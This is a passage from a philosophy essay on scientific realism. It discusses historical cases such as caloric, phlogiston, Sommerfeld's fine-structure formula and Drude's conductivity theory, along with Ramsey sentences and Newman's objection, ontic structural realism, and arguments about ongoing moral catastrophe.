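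However, heat divided by temperature does pass through the ideal engine undiminished, since it is about 0.268 at both ends (100/373 and 73.2/273). Clausius later called this quantity entropy. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, warns that dropping a word can hide continuity between theories, just as keeping one can hide a radical change. If physicists had kept "caloric" as the name for entropy, Carnot's theory might now be a standard example of a theory that survived.

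To support his view that caloric was not central, Psillos also quoted cautious passages from Lavoisier, Laplace and the chemist Joseph Black to show that they had not fully believed in it. Stanford answered that these passages are unrepresentative, and that Lavoisier and Laplace relied on caloric whenever they had to explain something. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that ordinary standards of historical evidence can settle what Black and Lavoisier believed. But Votsis is right that the answer wouldn't decide the philosophical question. How firmly scientists believe in something doesn't show whether their derivations need it.

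### Phlogiston

The phlogiston theory made at least one striking prediction. Joseph Priestley thought that a metal was its calx (the powder left by heating it in air) combined with phlogiston, and that hydrogen, then called "inflammable air," was phlogiston, or nearly so. He therefore expected that lead calx heated in hydrogen would absorb the gas and turn back into metal, and in the early 1780s he found that it did. The claim that hydrogen can reverse what burning does to a metal was enough for this prediction, and it is again weaker than the theory's central idea. Chemists still accept that claim, although they now say that hydrogen removes oxygen from the calx.

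Kitcher tried to save more of Priestley's claims by looking at what he meant on each occasion. "Dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen when Priestley meant the gas he had breathed, but to nothing when he meant air from which phlogiston had been removed. Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, replies that, on this account, Priestley's words referred to something real only where they did not depend on his theory. This gives us no reason to trust the theoretical descriptions in today's chemistry, which the realist wanted to defend.

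### Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen

*Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism* (Vickers 2018) discusses a case that many philosophers consider the hardest for realists. Hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies. In 1913 Niels Bohr explained them by supposing that its electron can move only in certain circular orbits. The orbits are numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it takes 13.6/n² electronvolts to free an electron from orbit n. But in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had found that some of hydrogen's spectral lines consist of several lines very close together, a splitting called the *fine structure*.

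Arnold Sommerfeld explained it in 1916 by allowing elliptical orbits. A second whole number, k, which runs from 1 to n, gives the electron's angular momentum and the shape of its orbit. The orbit is a circle if k equals n. For n = 2 and k = 1, it is an ellipse half as wide as it is long. An electron on a narrow ellipse moves very fast when it is close to the nucleus, and by special relativity this slightly changes its energy. Sommerfeld derived the following formula for the energy, including the electron's rest energy mc²:

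E = mc² [1 + α²Z² / (n − k + √(k² − α²Z²))²]^(−1/2)

Here m is the electron's mass, c is the speed of light, Z is the number of protons in the nucleus, and α, about 1/137, measures the strength of the electric force. For hydrogen, where Z is 1, a good approximation in electronvolts is

E ≈ mc² − (13.6/n²) [1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − 3/4)]

When n is 2, the term n/k is 2 for the ellipse and 1 for the circle, so the two energies differ by 13.6 × α²/16, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts. This is roughly 1/75,000 of the electron's binding energy.

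In 1928 Paul Dirac published a relativistic quantum theory of the electron. It has no orbits, and it includes the electron's intrinsic angular momentum, called spin, which Sommerfeld had not known about. Dirac's formula for the energy levels is nevertheless the same as Sommerfeld's, with k replaced by j + ½, where j is the electron's total angular momentum from its motion and spin. When n is 2, j is ½ or 3/2, so j + ½ is 1 or 2, and the splitting is the same 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts.

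A realist might object that Sommerfeld's success was less complete than it looks. The formula gives the energy levels, but predicting the spectrum also requires a rule for which jumps between levels occur. According to Vickers, the historian Helge Kragh found six versions of the theory with different rules between 1916 and 1926, and none fitted the data perfectly. If k must change by one, for instance, hydrogen's red line has three components, while Dirac's theory gives it five. But physicists at the time did not consider these problems serious, and Vickers doubts that a realist who knows the theory was later discarded is a better judge of the evidence than they were.

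Many physicists have called the agreement a coincidence, and the usual explanation is that Sommerfeld left out both the electron's wave nature and its spin, and the two errors cancelled. Erwin Schrödinger's first attempt at a wave theory, in 1925, corrected only the first error and made the prediction worse. He treated the electron as a relativistic wave but left out spin, and got Sommerfeld's formula with k replaced by ½, 3/2 and so on. These values make the splitting for n = 2 about 12 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts, which is much too large. Spin shifts each value up or down by another half, making it a whole number again.

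In *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?* (2012), Vickers wrote that a realist explanation of the fine-structure success was "almost certainly impossible". By 2018 he thought Sommerfeld's and Dirac's theories shared enough structure to explain it. He argued that talk of cancelling errors is misleading because it suggests two independent mistakes, while spin is built into Dirac's equation and cannot be removed to see what difference it makes. He also drew on a mathematical analysis by the physicist Lawrence Biedenharn, which suggested that Sommerfeld's derivation would have worked with less specific assumptions about orbits, and that the structure Sommerfeld left out makes no difference to the energy levels.

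The best answer is that the form of the equation supports structural realism, but Sommerfeld got the whole numbers in it by luck. Sommerfeld's orbits, Schrödinger's spinless waves and Dirac's theory all lead to the same expression, with different numbers in place of k. The expression survived because all three combine special relativity with an inverse-square attraction. But the size of the splitting depends on k being a whole number, and Sommerfeld had no good reason for that. In his theory k was also the angular momentum of the orbit, so the lowest state had one unit of it, whereas in modern theory that state has no orbital angular momentum. Someone in 1920 who believed only the structure of Sommerfeld's theory would still have believed something false about how energy depends on angular momentum.

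The formula that passed unchanged from Sommerfeld to Dirac is also only approximately right. In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford found that two states of hydrogen to which Dirac had assigned the same energy differ by about a tenth of the fine-structure splitting.

### Errors that cancel in a metal

*Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero, 2025) describes a clearer case of success by coincidence. Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. The ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity, divided by temperature, is nearly the same for all of them, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ in SI units. In 1900 Paul Drude explained this by treating the electrons in a metal as a gas of tiny balls. His theory gives (3/2)(k_B/e)², or 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and e is the electron's charge. He hadn't used the measured ratio to build the theory, so the result counts as a novel prediction.

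The ratio of a metal's thermal to electrical conductivity, divided by temperature, depends on the square of the electrons' speed multiplied by their heat capacity. At room temperature, Drude's value for the squared speed was about 100 times too small and his value for the heat capacity about 100 times too large. Sommerfeld corrected both in 1928 using quantum theory and got (π²/3)(k_B/e)², or 2.44 × 10⁻⁸. If Drude had corrected only one of his errors, his prediction would have been off by a factor of about 100. Pizzochero concludes that making a false theory truer need not make it more successful. By luck, Drude also made a slip in his original calculation that doubled his answer and brought it closer to the measured value.

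Pizzochero thinks a structural realist would find this case harder than the fine structure. Drude's equations did not survive intact, and he had the effects of temperature backwards. In his theory the electrons' speed depends on temperature and their heat capacity does not, while in Sommerfeld's the reverse is true. Still, Drude's success was only partly luck. Both theories assume that the same electrons carry the charge and the heat, and that the time between their collisions affects both conductivities equally. These assumptions have largely survived, and they help explain why the ratio varies so little between metals. Drude was lucky with the number in front of (k_B/e)², which these assumptions do not determine.

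The case also shows a weakness in Vickers and Alai's test. The two values Drude got wrong affect his prediction only through their product. A realist could therefore drop both values and keep only the weaker claim that their product is roughly right, but this claim adds little to the prediction itself.

### Whether selective realists rely on hindsight

Stanford's best-known objection is that selective realists use present science to decide both which parts of a past theory were true and which parts produced its success, so it is no surprise that the two sets of parts coincide.

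Psillos replied in 2009 that one can work out what produced a theory's successes, which are a matter of record, without asking what came later. His example is Einstein, who accepted that Newton's law explained most of the drift in Mercury's orbit before he had his own theory of gravity. This shows that a scientist can identify which part of a theory works before its replacement exists. However, the example favours Psillos's case, because Einstein already knew from special relativity that Newton's instantaneous force had to be abandoned.

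Stanford gives examples of scientists who misjudged which parts of their theories were essential. Maxwell insisted in 1873 that energy travelling between two bodies must be in some material medium on the way. Lavoisier wrote that one can hardly think about heat without assuming a special fluid. In 1892 the biologist August Weismann argued that cells of different kinds must contain different hereditary material, so an embryo must share it out unequally as its cells divide. Nearly all the cells in a body have the same genes and differ in which ones are active. Stanford infers that scientists are unreliable at making such judgments about their own theories, and that we probably are too.

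These examples are clearer evidence against trusting scientists' convictions than against checking their derivations. A contemporary who applied Vickers and Alai's test to Maxwell's calculation of the speed of light could have seen that it did not need a material medium. Weismann's case is a more serious problem for the test because he had no calculation to check. He thought his conclusion was inevitable because he had not imagined that identical material could act differently in different cells.

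*A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (Vickers 2013) considers a method for identifying at least some idle posits in advance. Such a method can safely remove posits that a derivation never used, but it cannot guarantee that the rest are correct. For example, a physicist who examined Sommerfeld's derivation in 1920 would have kept the rule that angular momentum comes in whole units, because the result depended on it.

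### Further counterexamples

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two papers from 2021 directly target the revised test. Florian Boge takes his cases from nuclear physics and from the measurement of mental abilities. One difficulty in nuclear physics is that the assumptions behind successful predictions can contradict one another if taken literally. To calculate how much energy holds a nucleus together, physicists treat it as a drop of liquid whose particles interact strongly with their neighbours. To explain why certain nuclei are especially stable, they treat the same particles as moving almost independently. A realist can say that each model is approximately right about a different aspect of the nucleus, but then has to explain which aspect without just listing the model's successful predictions.

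Dana Tulodziecki's example is the theory that diseases such as cholera come from *miasma*, foul air given off by rotting matter. The theory implied that low-lying and dirty districts would suffer most. William Farr, a government statistician, found that London's cholera deaths in 1849 fell steadily with height above the Thames. The main reason was contaminated water, not air. Here too a realist can retreat to a weaker claim, that filth produces something harmful which reaches people in low places more often. That claim was true, but it leaves open whether to clean the air or the water.

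Stanford also has an example for structural realists, a law of inheritance that Francis Galton published in 1897. Under this law, each parent contributes a quarter of a person's inheritance, each grandparent a sixteenth, and so on back through the generations. The law still predicts the average distribution of some traits in a population, but its fractions do not describe how inheritance works, since grandparents pass on genes only through parents. The equation remained useful for prediction after biologists stopped regarding it as a description of any basic structure.

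### How the cases were chosen

In 2002 Lyons published a list of thirteen false theories with impressive successes, and in 2013 Vickers published a list of twenty. Seven subjects appear on both: caloric, phlogiston, Fresnel's ether, Rankine's vortex theory of heat, Kekulé's theory of benzene, Bohr's atom and Dirac's theory of the electron. Together the two lists cover about 26 cases. These are better evidence than Laudan's list because most involve definite predictions, but they vary widely. Lyons includes Newtonian mechanics and Mendeleev's periodic law, which most realists would call approximately true, while Vickers includes Velikovsky's prediction about Venus.

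Philosophers listed these cases because they looked bad for realism, so we cannot use the lists to estimate how often discarded ideas produce successful predictions. To do that, someone would have to collect all the novel predictions made in a field over some period, successful or not, before examining how scientists derived them.

A realist who claims only that successful theories are usually close to the truth can treat the Drude case as an exception. Pizzochero compares this reply to saying that high marks usually come from understanding, even if one student cheats. Vickers thinks the reply is less convincing the more impressive the success, and Sommerfeld's was among the most impressive. If a radically false theory can yield such a precise formula, precision alone can't distinguish true theories from false ones.

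Realists have mostly responded by narrowing what they defend. Lyons, in *Epistemic selectivity, historical threats, and the non-epistemic tenets of scientific realism*, agrees that this has made their position more plausible. But each narrowing leaves realists with less they can believe about present science. A realist who keeps only the weakest premises behind Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound can answer Chang, but can say very little about what heat is.

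## Formal results on what knowledge of structure amounts to

Realists who keep narrowing their position may end up believing nothing that a sceptic about unobservable things would deny. This risk is greatest for structural realists, who claim to know only how unobservable things are related. Logicians have made this claim precise, and on the most straightforward reading it adds almost nothing to a theory's observable predictions. Structural realists can avoid this result by claiming to know more, but the additional claims may not survive scientific revolutions.

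### Structures and isomorphism

A *structure* is a set of objects with one or more relations on it. Suppose Ann is taller than Ben, who is taller than Cal. The objects are the three people, and "taller than" holds of three ordered pairs: (Ann, Ben), (Ben, Cal) and (Ann, Cal). Suppose also that a red suitcase is heavier than a blue one, which is heavier than a green one. If we match Ann with the red suitcase, Ben with the blue and Cal with the green, one person is taller than another exactly when the first person's suitcase is heavier. A one-to-one match that preserves relations in this way is an *isomorphism*, and two structures are isomorphic if such a match exists.

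Structures of the same size can differ. In rock, paper, scissors, "beats" also holds of three pairs, since rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. But no matching of the three moves with the three people is an isomorphism, because Ann is taller than the other two people and no move beats the other two.

Logicians usually identify a relation with the list of pairs it holds of, which leaves out what the relation is. If all animals with hearts have kidneys and vice versa, "has a heart" and "has a kidney" pick out the same animals, although they are different properties. Equations leave out the same kind of information. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, give the example of Hooke's law, F = −ks, where s is how far a spring has stretched, F is the force with which it pulls back and k is a constant. The structure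 is the set of pairs of numbers that satisfy the equation, and it would be the same if the numbers measured something else.

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the world outside our minds. He reasoned that we are directly aware only of our own perceptions, but different perceptions have different causes, and the relations among the causes mirror the relations among the perceptions. If one note sounds higher than a second, and the second higher than a third, then some relation puts the causes of the three sounds in the same order, but we can't infer that this relation resembles pitch. Russell therefore recommended "complete agnosticism" about everything in the physical world except its mathematical properties.

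### Ramsey sentences

Many structural realists now state their view with a device that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey invented in 1929. The *Ramsey sentence* of a theory replaces each theoretical term with "there is something that". Take a toy theory with two lines:

1. Every rock that fogs a wrapped photographic plate contains radium.
2. Every rock that contains radium makes a Geiger counter click.

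Anyone can observe the fogging and the clicks, but "contains radium" is a theoretical term. The Ramsey sentence is: there is a property X such that every rock that fogs a plate has X, and every rock that has X makes a Geiger counter click. In symbols, with F for fogging plates and C for causing clicks, it is

∃X [∀r (Fr → Xr) & ∀r (Xr → Cr)]

Both the theory and its Ramsey sentence imply that every rock that fogs a plate makes a counter click. As Ketland proves in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004), a theory and its Ramsey sentence always have the same observable consequences. An informal version of the argument has two steps:

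1. The theory implies its Ramsey sentence, because if radium fits the description, then something does. So anything that follows from the Ramsey sentence also follows from the theory.
2. Suppose that a claim about observable things follows from the theory. Its proof can use the two lines about radium but not the meaning of the word, so the same proof works with X in place of "contains radium". The claim therefore follows from the Ramsey sentence too.

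The Ramsey sentence asserts that something unobservable fits the description, so it still commits us to unobservable things. This appealed to the philosopher Grover Maxwell, who wanted to explain how we can know about things we have never experienced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that we know them only by description, through their place in a structure. Elie Zahar argues similarly in *Ramseyfication and structural realism* that we can know such objects only through a network of conjectures that implicitly defines them.

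Worrall and Zahar took the Ramsey sentence to state everything a theory tells us about the world. This suits their answer to the pessimistic meta-induction, because a chemist who discovered that something other than radium causes the clicks would have to give up the theory but could keep its Ramsey sentence.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman had already found the weakness in this approach when he reviewed Russell's book in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). (The trilemma described earlier is by a different Newman.) Suppose a physicist claims to know only that some relation puts four unobservable objects in a line, with a first, a second, a third and a fourth. This is true of any four objects whatever:

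1. Take any four objects and call them a, b, c and d, in any order.
2. Let R be the relation that consists of the pairs (a, b), (a, c), (a, d), (b, c), (b, d) and (c, d).
3. R puts a before the other three, b before c and d, and c before d, so it puts the four objects in a line.
4. Therefore some relation puts them in a line.

The proof works equally well for four electrons or four galaxies. Four objects form 16 ordered pairs, counting each object's pairing with itself, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, relations on them. Of these, 24 put the objects in a line, one for each possible order. All of these relations exist if the objects do, so the physicist's claim can be false only if the number of objects is wrong. By contrast, the claim that all four objects differ in mass could easily be false, because it specifies which relation puts them in order.

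Newman concluded that any collection of things can have any given structure, "provided there are the right number of them". Russell acknowledged the problem in a letter of 24 April 1928, but said that he had never really limited our knowledge to pure structure. He had also assumed that perceptions are continuous in space and time with their causes. Scholars still dispute how much he conceded. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the published letter is missing a crucial "not".

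The toy theory shows how the objection applies to Ramsey sentences. Suppose every rock that fogs a plate makes a counter click. Then the Ramsey sentence is true even if no rock contains radium or anything like it, because the property of fogging plates can serve as X. Every rock that fogs a plate has that property, and every rock that has it makes a counter click. The Ramsey sentence is therefore equivalent to the theory's observable prediction.

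William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman extended the objection to Ramsey sentences in general in 1985, and Ketland worked out an exact version. A *model* of a theory is an arrangement of objects and relations in which all the theory's sentences are true. The theorem is that a Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that matches the observable part of the world and contains as many unobservable objects as the world does. One direction is easy. If the Ramsey sentence is true, some relations in the world fit the theory, so the world with those relations is such a model. The other direction generalises the proof about four objects:

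1. Start with a model that meets both conditions. Match its observable objects with the real ones so that all the observable relations agree.
2. Match its unobservable objects with the real ones in any way at all. This is possible because there are equally many of each.
3. For every theoretical relation in the model, define a relation that holds among real objects exactly when the original relation holds among their counterparts in the model.
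4. The real objects now stand in relations of the form that the theory requires, so the Ramsey sentence is true.

Demopoulos and Friedman thought that, given the right number of objects, a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if the theory is consistent and all its observable consequences are true. Ketland shows that these conditions aren't quite sufficient when there are infinitely many objects. His example is a theory of arithmetic in which the ordinary numbers play the role of observable objects. For each number 0, 1, 2 and so on, the theory implies that this number lacks a certain property, but it also implies that some number has it. All its purely arithmetical consequences are true, but it has no model that contains only the ordinary numbers. The correction makes little difference to the philosophical problem.

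A Ramsey sentence is false if the theory's predictions fail, so it is not a truth of logic. But someone who believes it believes little more than van Fraassen's constructive empiricist does. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) draws this conclusion from the theorem and identifies the number of objects as the only difference between the two views. Even this number may be left open, since many theories have models of different sizes. Zahar replied that a Ramsey sentence implies generalisations, such as that all copper is denser than water, while observers can check only particular pieces of copper. But Frigg and Votsis point out that empiricists can also believe generalisations about observable things, so this doesn't separate the two positions.

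There is a related result from 1973, when Jane English showed that Ramsey sentences with the same observable consequences cannot contradict one another. If Fresnel's and MacCullagh's incompatible theories of the ether agreed about everything observable, for example, their Ramsey sentences could both be true. That may look like an advantage, but it would hold for any two theories that agree about observations, however different their accounts of what lies behind them. (A later section discusses a parallel problem in translating an agent's goal into a new model of the world.)

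### Replies and their costs

Newman recognised that his objection fails if we can distinguish real relations from those someone has constructed by listing pairs. The only way he could see to do this was to treat some relations as more important than others, and he thought it absurd to take importance as a basic feature of the world. In 1983 David Lewis accepted a similar idea, arguing that some properties, such as mass, are more *natural* than others, such as being either an electron or a teapot. The claim that some natural relation puts four objects in a line can be false, because the four might not differ in any natural respect.

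In *Ramseyfication and theoretical content* (2006), Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi object to this reply that ordinary realists also believe in natural kinds, and that scientists have often changed their minds about which kinds are natural. Eighteenth-century chemists would have counted phlogiston as one. Psillos adds that we may be unable to recognise natural relations without knowing more than structure. This is a problem for the claim that we know *only* structure, but the extra knowledge could be quite modest. We can have good reason to think that some natural property explains the clicks without knowing which one it is, as a detective can know that someone broke in without having a suspect. Melia and Saatsi also consider restricting the relations to those that are intrinsic, qualitative, contingent or causal, and find none of these restrictions satisfactory. The qualitative relations, for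 instance, include arbitrary combinations of natural ones, so almost any structure would still exist.

Votsis defends Russell by starting from causes. Russell claimed that the particular relation that causes us to hear three notes in order has a certain form, not merely that some relation has it, and that particular relation may or may not have it. This defense answers Newman if Russell was right that relations among causes mirror relations among perceptions. But it also assumes that our perceptions have a unique structure, and Frigg has argued that one thing can have several structures, depending on how we describe it.

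Pierre Cruse's reply keeps more of the theory's original vocabulary. We can see that a cat is smaller than a dog, and we use the same word when we say that an atom is smaller than a molecule, so Cruse sees no reason to replace "smaller" with a variable when a theory applies it to things too small to see. If we keep such words, a Ramsey sentence can include substantial claims, such as that four unobservable objects are ordered by size or that a certain molecule is octahedral. However, Peter Ainsworth proved a theorem very like Ketland's for the revised sentences. They still give no information about relations that we cannot observe between any objects, such as differences in charge or spin, and physicists need theories most for these relations.

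Melia and Saatsi prefer to add terms for what must happen, such as "it is physically necessary that". A list of pairs records only how things actually are, whereas a law also implies what would happen in other circumstances. On this view, the structure we know is *modal*, meaning that it concerns what could and could not happen. One drawback is that structural realists have to treat physical necessity as basic or explain it in some other way.

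Ruyant (2018), in *Structural Realism or Modal Empiricism?*, argues that this reply fails because Newman's objection applies again once we represent necessity as truth in all physically possible worlds. The toy theory's modal Ramsey sentence is that there is a property X such that, necessarily, every rock that fogs a plate has X and every rock that has X makes a counter click. If we again let X be the property of fogging plates, the sentence is true as long as rocks that fog plates *necessarily* make counters click. This condition goes beyond constructive empiricism, since it covers rocks that could have existed but don't, but it is still only about what people would observe. Ruyant calls the resulting position *modal empiricism*.

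Other philosophers blame the Ramsey sentence itself. Dewar (2017) argues in *Ramsey equivalence* that if it expressed a theory's structure, two theories would have the same structure whenever their Ramsey sentences were logically equivalent, which he finds implausible. Raatikainen argues in *Ramsification and Inductive Inference* that a Ramsey sentence may lose the inductive links between theory and observation. It keeps everything that follows from the theory by deduction, but scientists also use theories to judge what is probable, and replacing a theory's terms may not preserve those judgments. However, giving up Ramsey sentences does not by itself answer Newman, who never mentioned them. French and Ladyman suggested treating a theory as a collection of models instead of sentences, but Ainsworth showed that the problem arises there too.

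### Ontic structural realism

The view discussed so far is *epistemic structural realism*, which limits what we can know to structure. Most of its defenders assume that there are also objects, with natures we cannot discover. *Ontic structural realism*, the stronger version that Ladyman proposed, is a view about what exists. He developed it with Steven French, and later with Don Ross in the 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. In its strongest form, there are no individual objects, only relations. In weaker forms, there are objects, but they depend on relations or are no more basic than relations.

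Ladyman and Ross regard talk of objects as a practical way to keep track of *real patterns*, roughly, regularities that help us predict and explain things. For example, a wave is a real pattern to a surfer, although it has no sharp edges and soon disappears.

Ontic structural realists answer Newman by denying that a relation is just a list of pairs. They believe in physical relations, which have implications for what can and cannot happen. This blocks the proof, but it means they no longer use "structure" in the abstract sense defined above. Frigg and Votsis think the view would be hopeless if it relied on that sense. A ball bouncing on a spring and the voltage in an electrical circuit can obey the same equation, so abstract structure alone cannot determine what a physical thing is.

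Much of the motivation for the view comes from quantum mechanics. Suppose that two particles of the same kind can each be in state a or state b, and write ab when the first is in a and the second is in b. Two coins in the same situation would have four possible arrangements: aa, ab, ba and bb. Quantum mechanics allows these four states instead:

- aa
- bb
- (ab + ba)/√2
- (ab − ba)/√2

Bosons, such as photons, can be in any of the first three states, and fermions, such as electrons, can be only in the last. If all the permitted states are equally likely, a measurement will find two coins in different states half the time, two bosons a third of the time and two fermions always. In the two combined states, the pair has a definite state, but neither particle is definitely in a or in b.

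French and Michael Redhead showed in 1988 that in all four states the two particles have the same probabilities for every measurement, including measurements of position. According to a principle that goes back to Leibniz, things that share all their properties are the same thing. Since there are two particles, either they are not individuals, or what makes each of them the particular thing it is lies beyond anything we can measure. Quantum mechanics is compatible with both options. Ladyman argued that because our best physics leaves open even whether objects are individuals, realists should believe in the structure common to both descriptions instead of in objects.

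This is a weak reason to give up objects. Physics leaves many metaphysical questions open, and Anjan Chakravartty points out that we can raise the same question about everyday things. Simon Saunders denies that the two electrons are indistinguishable. When they are in a state of opposite spin, each has a relation to the other that it cannot have to itself, so there must be two of them. If he is right, we can keep the electrons as individuals and let their relations distinguish them. Saunders thought this doesn't work for bosons, but others have since disputed that.

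The most common objection to ontic structural realism is that relations need things to relate. It is hard to see how "is larger than" could hold in a world that contains nothing large or small. Ladyman and Ross reply that the things related turn out to be structures themselves. A molecule is an arrangement of atoms, an atom is an arrangement of smaller particles, and this may go on forever. But physicists have found no parts inside an electron, so the reply relies on the unproved claim that nature has no lowest level. Michael Esfeld and Vincent Lam have a safer answer. They accept that relations need objects and hold only that objects have no properties apart from their relations. This version avoids the objection, but it gives up the claim that structure is all there is.

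Ruyant adds that laws leave some facts undetermined. Suppose a law gives an atom an even chance of decaying within the next hour, and it decays. The modal structure includes both possibilities and their probabilities, but not the fact that this atom decayed. Anyone who thinks there is only structure has to account for such facts.

### Which versions still answer the pessimistic meta-induction

Structural realists wanted to explain the success of scientific theories without believing the parts that scientists later discard. The table shows what each version of structural realism adds to the observable facts and how well that addition has survived changes of theory.

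| Version | What it adds to the observable facts | Does the addition survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Ramsey sentence | At most the number of unobservable objects | Usually, but it explains nothing |
| Restricted to natural relations | Natural relations of the right form exist | Only without the theory's idle posits |
| Keeps words like "smaller" | Sizes, shapes and positions of unobservable things | Often not |
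| Adds physical necessity | What people would observe in other situations | Yes, under limited conditions |
| Ontic structural realism | Physical relations are basic or all there is | Only if the basic relations survive |

Apart from the number of objects, the plain Ramsey sentence asserts only that the theory fits the observations. It is therefore safe for the same reason that constructive empiricism is, but it doesn't explain the theory's success. Keeping ordinary words for unobservable things makes the Ramsey sentence less safe. For example, Sommerfeld gave the electron in hydrogen an elliptical path, and "elliptical" describes a shape we can see in larger things. A Ramsey sentence that kept the word would have kept one of the claims physicists later abandoned.

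The restriction to natural relations is more promising, but not if we apply it to whole theories. No natural quantity, not even the electric field, does everything that Fresnel's theory required of the ether's motion. If we first drop the requirements that his predictions did not need, the electric field fits the rest. The position then amounts to selective realism without names for the things posited. It can explain past successes, but as with other forms of selective realism, it is difficult to tell in advance which posits are idle. *Ramsey Sentence Realism as an Answer to the Pessimistic Meta-Induction* finds that Cruse and David Papineau's version solves the problems with Worrall's account but fails because its account of reference is incomplete.

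Philosophers disagree about whether modal structure survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of survival is Newton's explanation of why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth. Physicists have kept both the explanation and its implications for what would happen in other circumstances. Ruyant's counterexample is Galileo's law that falling bodies accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared. Later physics implies that bodies must fall at about this rate *if* they are near the surface of a planet with the Earth's mass and size. It doesn't follow that they must fall at this rate, since the Earth could have been heavier. The necessary connection survives only with a condition attached, which Galileo could not have stated.

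A structural realist can answer that the conditional law is real and that Galileo discovered part of it. This is reasonable for free fall, since we now know the missing condition. But for present theories, we can say only that their laws hold under conditions like those in which we have tested them. An empiricist who accepts physical necessity can agree with that.

Ontic structural realists need more than the approximate survival of equations, because they take the structure of physics to be what the world is fundamentally like. An equation that survives only as an approximation doesn't describe that structure exactly. In classical physics, multiplying position by momentum gives the same result in either order, but in quantum mechanics the order matters. Someone in 1900 who took the classical structure to be fundamental would have been wrong about what exists. The argument from indistinguishable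 particles is open to the same doubt, since it takes present quantum mechanics as a guide to what the world is made of.

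## The historical record of moral beliefs

Moral beliefs have changed as thoroughly as physical theories. Michael Huemer gives examples in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016). Aristotle described the just capture of slaves as a kind of hunting or war, and in the Middle Ages gossip and the theft of cabbages were capital offences. Structural realists ask whether anything in physics lasts through changes of theory, and whether lasting is a sign of truth. One can ask the same questions about moral beliefs.

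### The induction from past moral error

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives a moral counterpart of the pessimistic meta-induction. He calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe if it is serious, large in scale and involves many members of a society. Slavery qualifies because even people who owned no slaves bought what slaves produced. His argument runs roughly as follows:

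1. People can do grave wrong while sincerely believing that they are doing right.
2. Almost every past society did so.
3. We are in much the same position as those societies, which also thought they had the right values.
4. So we are probably doing grave wrong without knowing it.

Williams notes that the Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and owned slaves. He adds that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

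This conclusion is weaker than that of the pessimistic meta-induction. Williams infers only that we are making at least one terrible mistake, not that most of our moral beliefs are false. Few scientific realists would deny that present science contains a serious mistake somewhere. The weaker conclusion also protects him from the objection that he has to trust present values to condemn the Romans, because a society can be right about slavery and badly wrong about something else.

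Williams assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A relativist can reject the first premise, because relativism leaves nothing for a whole society to be mistaken about. But a version of the worry remains even if there are no objective moral truths. Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, doubts that morality is objective, yet still cares what he would think of his present choices after more learning and reflection.

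The third premise is the easiest to dispute, as *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019) acknowledges, though it adds that it would be arrogant to think our moral knowledge complete. But one can doubt the premise without thinking that. Roush, in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, argues that pessimists about science must show that the unreliability of past scientists is relevant to the reliability of present ones. Roush's subject is science, so applying the demand to morals is a further step, but it seems just as fair there.

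More of the people whom a policy harms can vote, publish and protest now than could in Rome. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer describes Peter Railton's theory that moral progress often comes from excluded groups, who cause unrest until others meet their demands. If Railton is right, modern societies should discover some moral errors sooner than Rome did. Animals, infants and people not yet born cannot vote, publish or protest, so one might expect any remaining errors to concern them.

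Williams's second argument does not depend on history. Suppose we are 95% sure of each of 15 independent claims, such as "legal abortion is not a moral catastrophe" and "the high rate of imprisonment is not a moral catastrophe." The probability that all 15 are true is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so we are more likely than not to be wrong about at least one.

He considers this estimate conservative, partly because many possible errors exclude each other. For example, we may be punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently, but not both. If all 15 errors excluded one another, the chance of making at least one would rise from 54% to 75%. But errors can also be correlated, and if all 15 claims depended on a single assumption, the chance would be only 5%. The 5% chance assigned to each error is also just an illustration. At 1% each, independent errors would give a total of 14%. The calculation is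 a good reason to be less confident in all our practices together than in each one separately, but it doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

### What has lasted

The best evidence of moral agreement concerns cooperation. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, argue that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of living together. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting what others already possess.

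Curry and colleagues looked for moral judgments about seven norms of cooperation in anthropologists' records of 60 societies. They report that the judgments they found uniformly treated cooperation as good, and that most of the norms appeared in most of the societies, equally often in every region. Sauer puts the share of positive judgments at 99.9%. However, the records did not mention every norm in every society, and a missing mention does not show that a society accepted the norm. Because the researchers looked only for judgments about cooperation, the study also cannot show how much of morality is about something else.

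Curry and colleagues' supplement lists earlier comparisons with similar results. One found broad agreement across India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia about how far people should tolerate various offences and how severely the state should punish them. Another rated loyalty to the local community as moderate or higher in 77 of 83 societies, but loyalty to the wider society in only 60 of 84.

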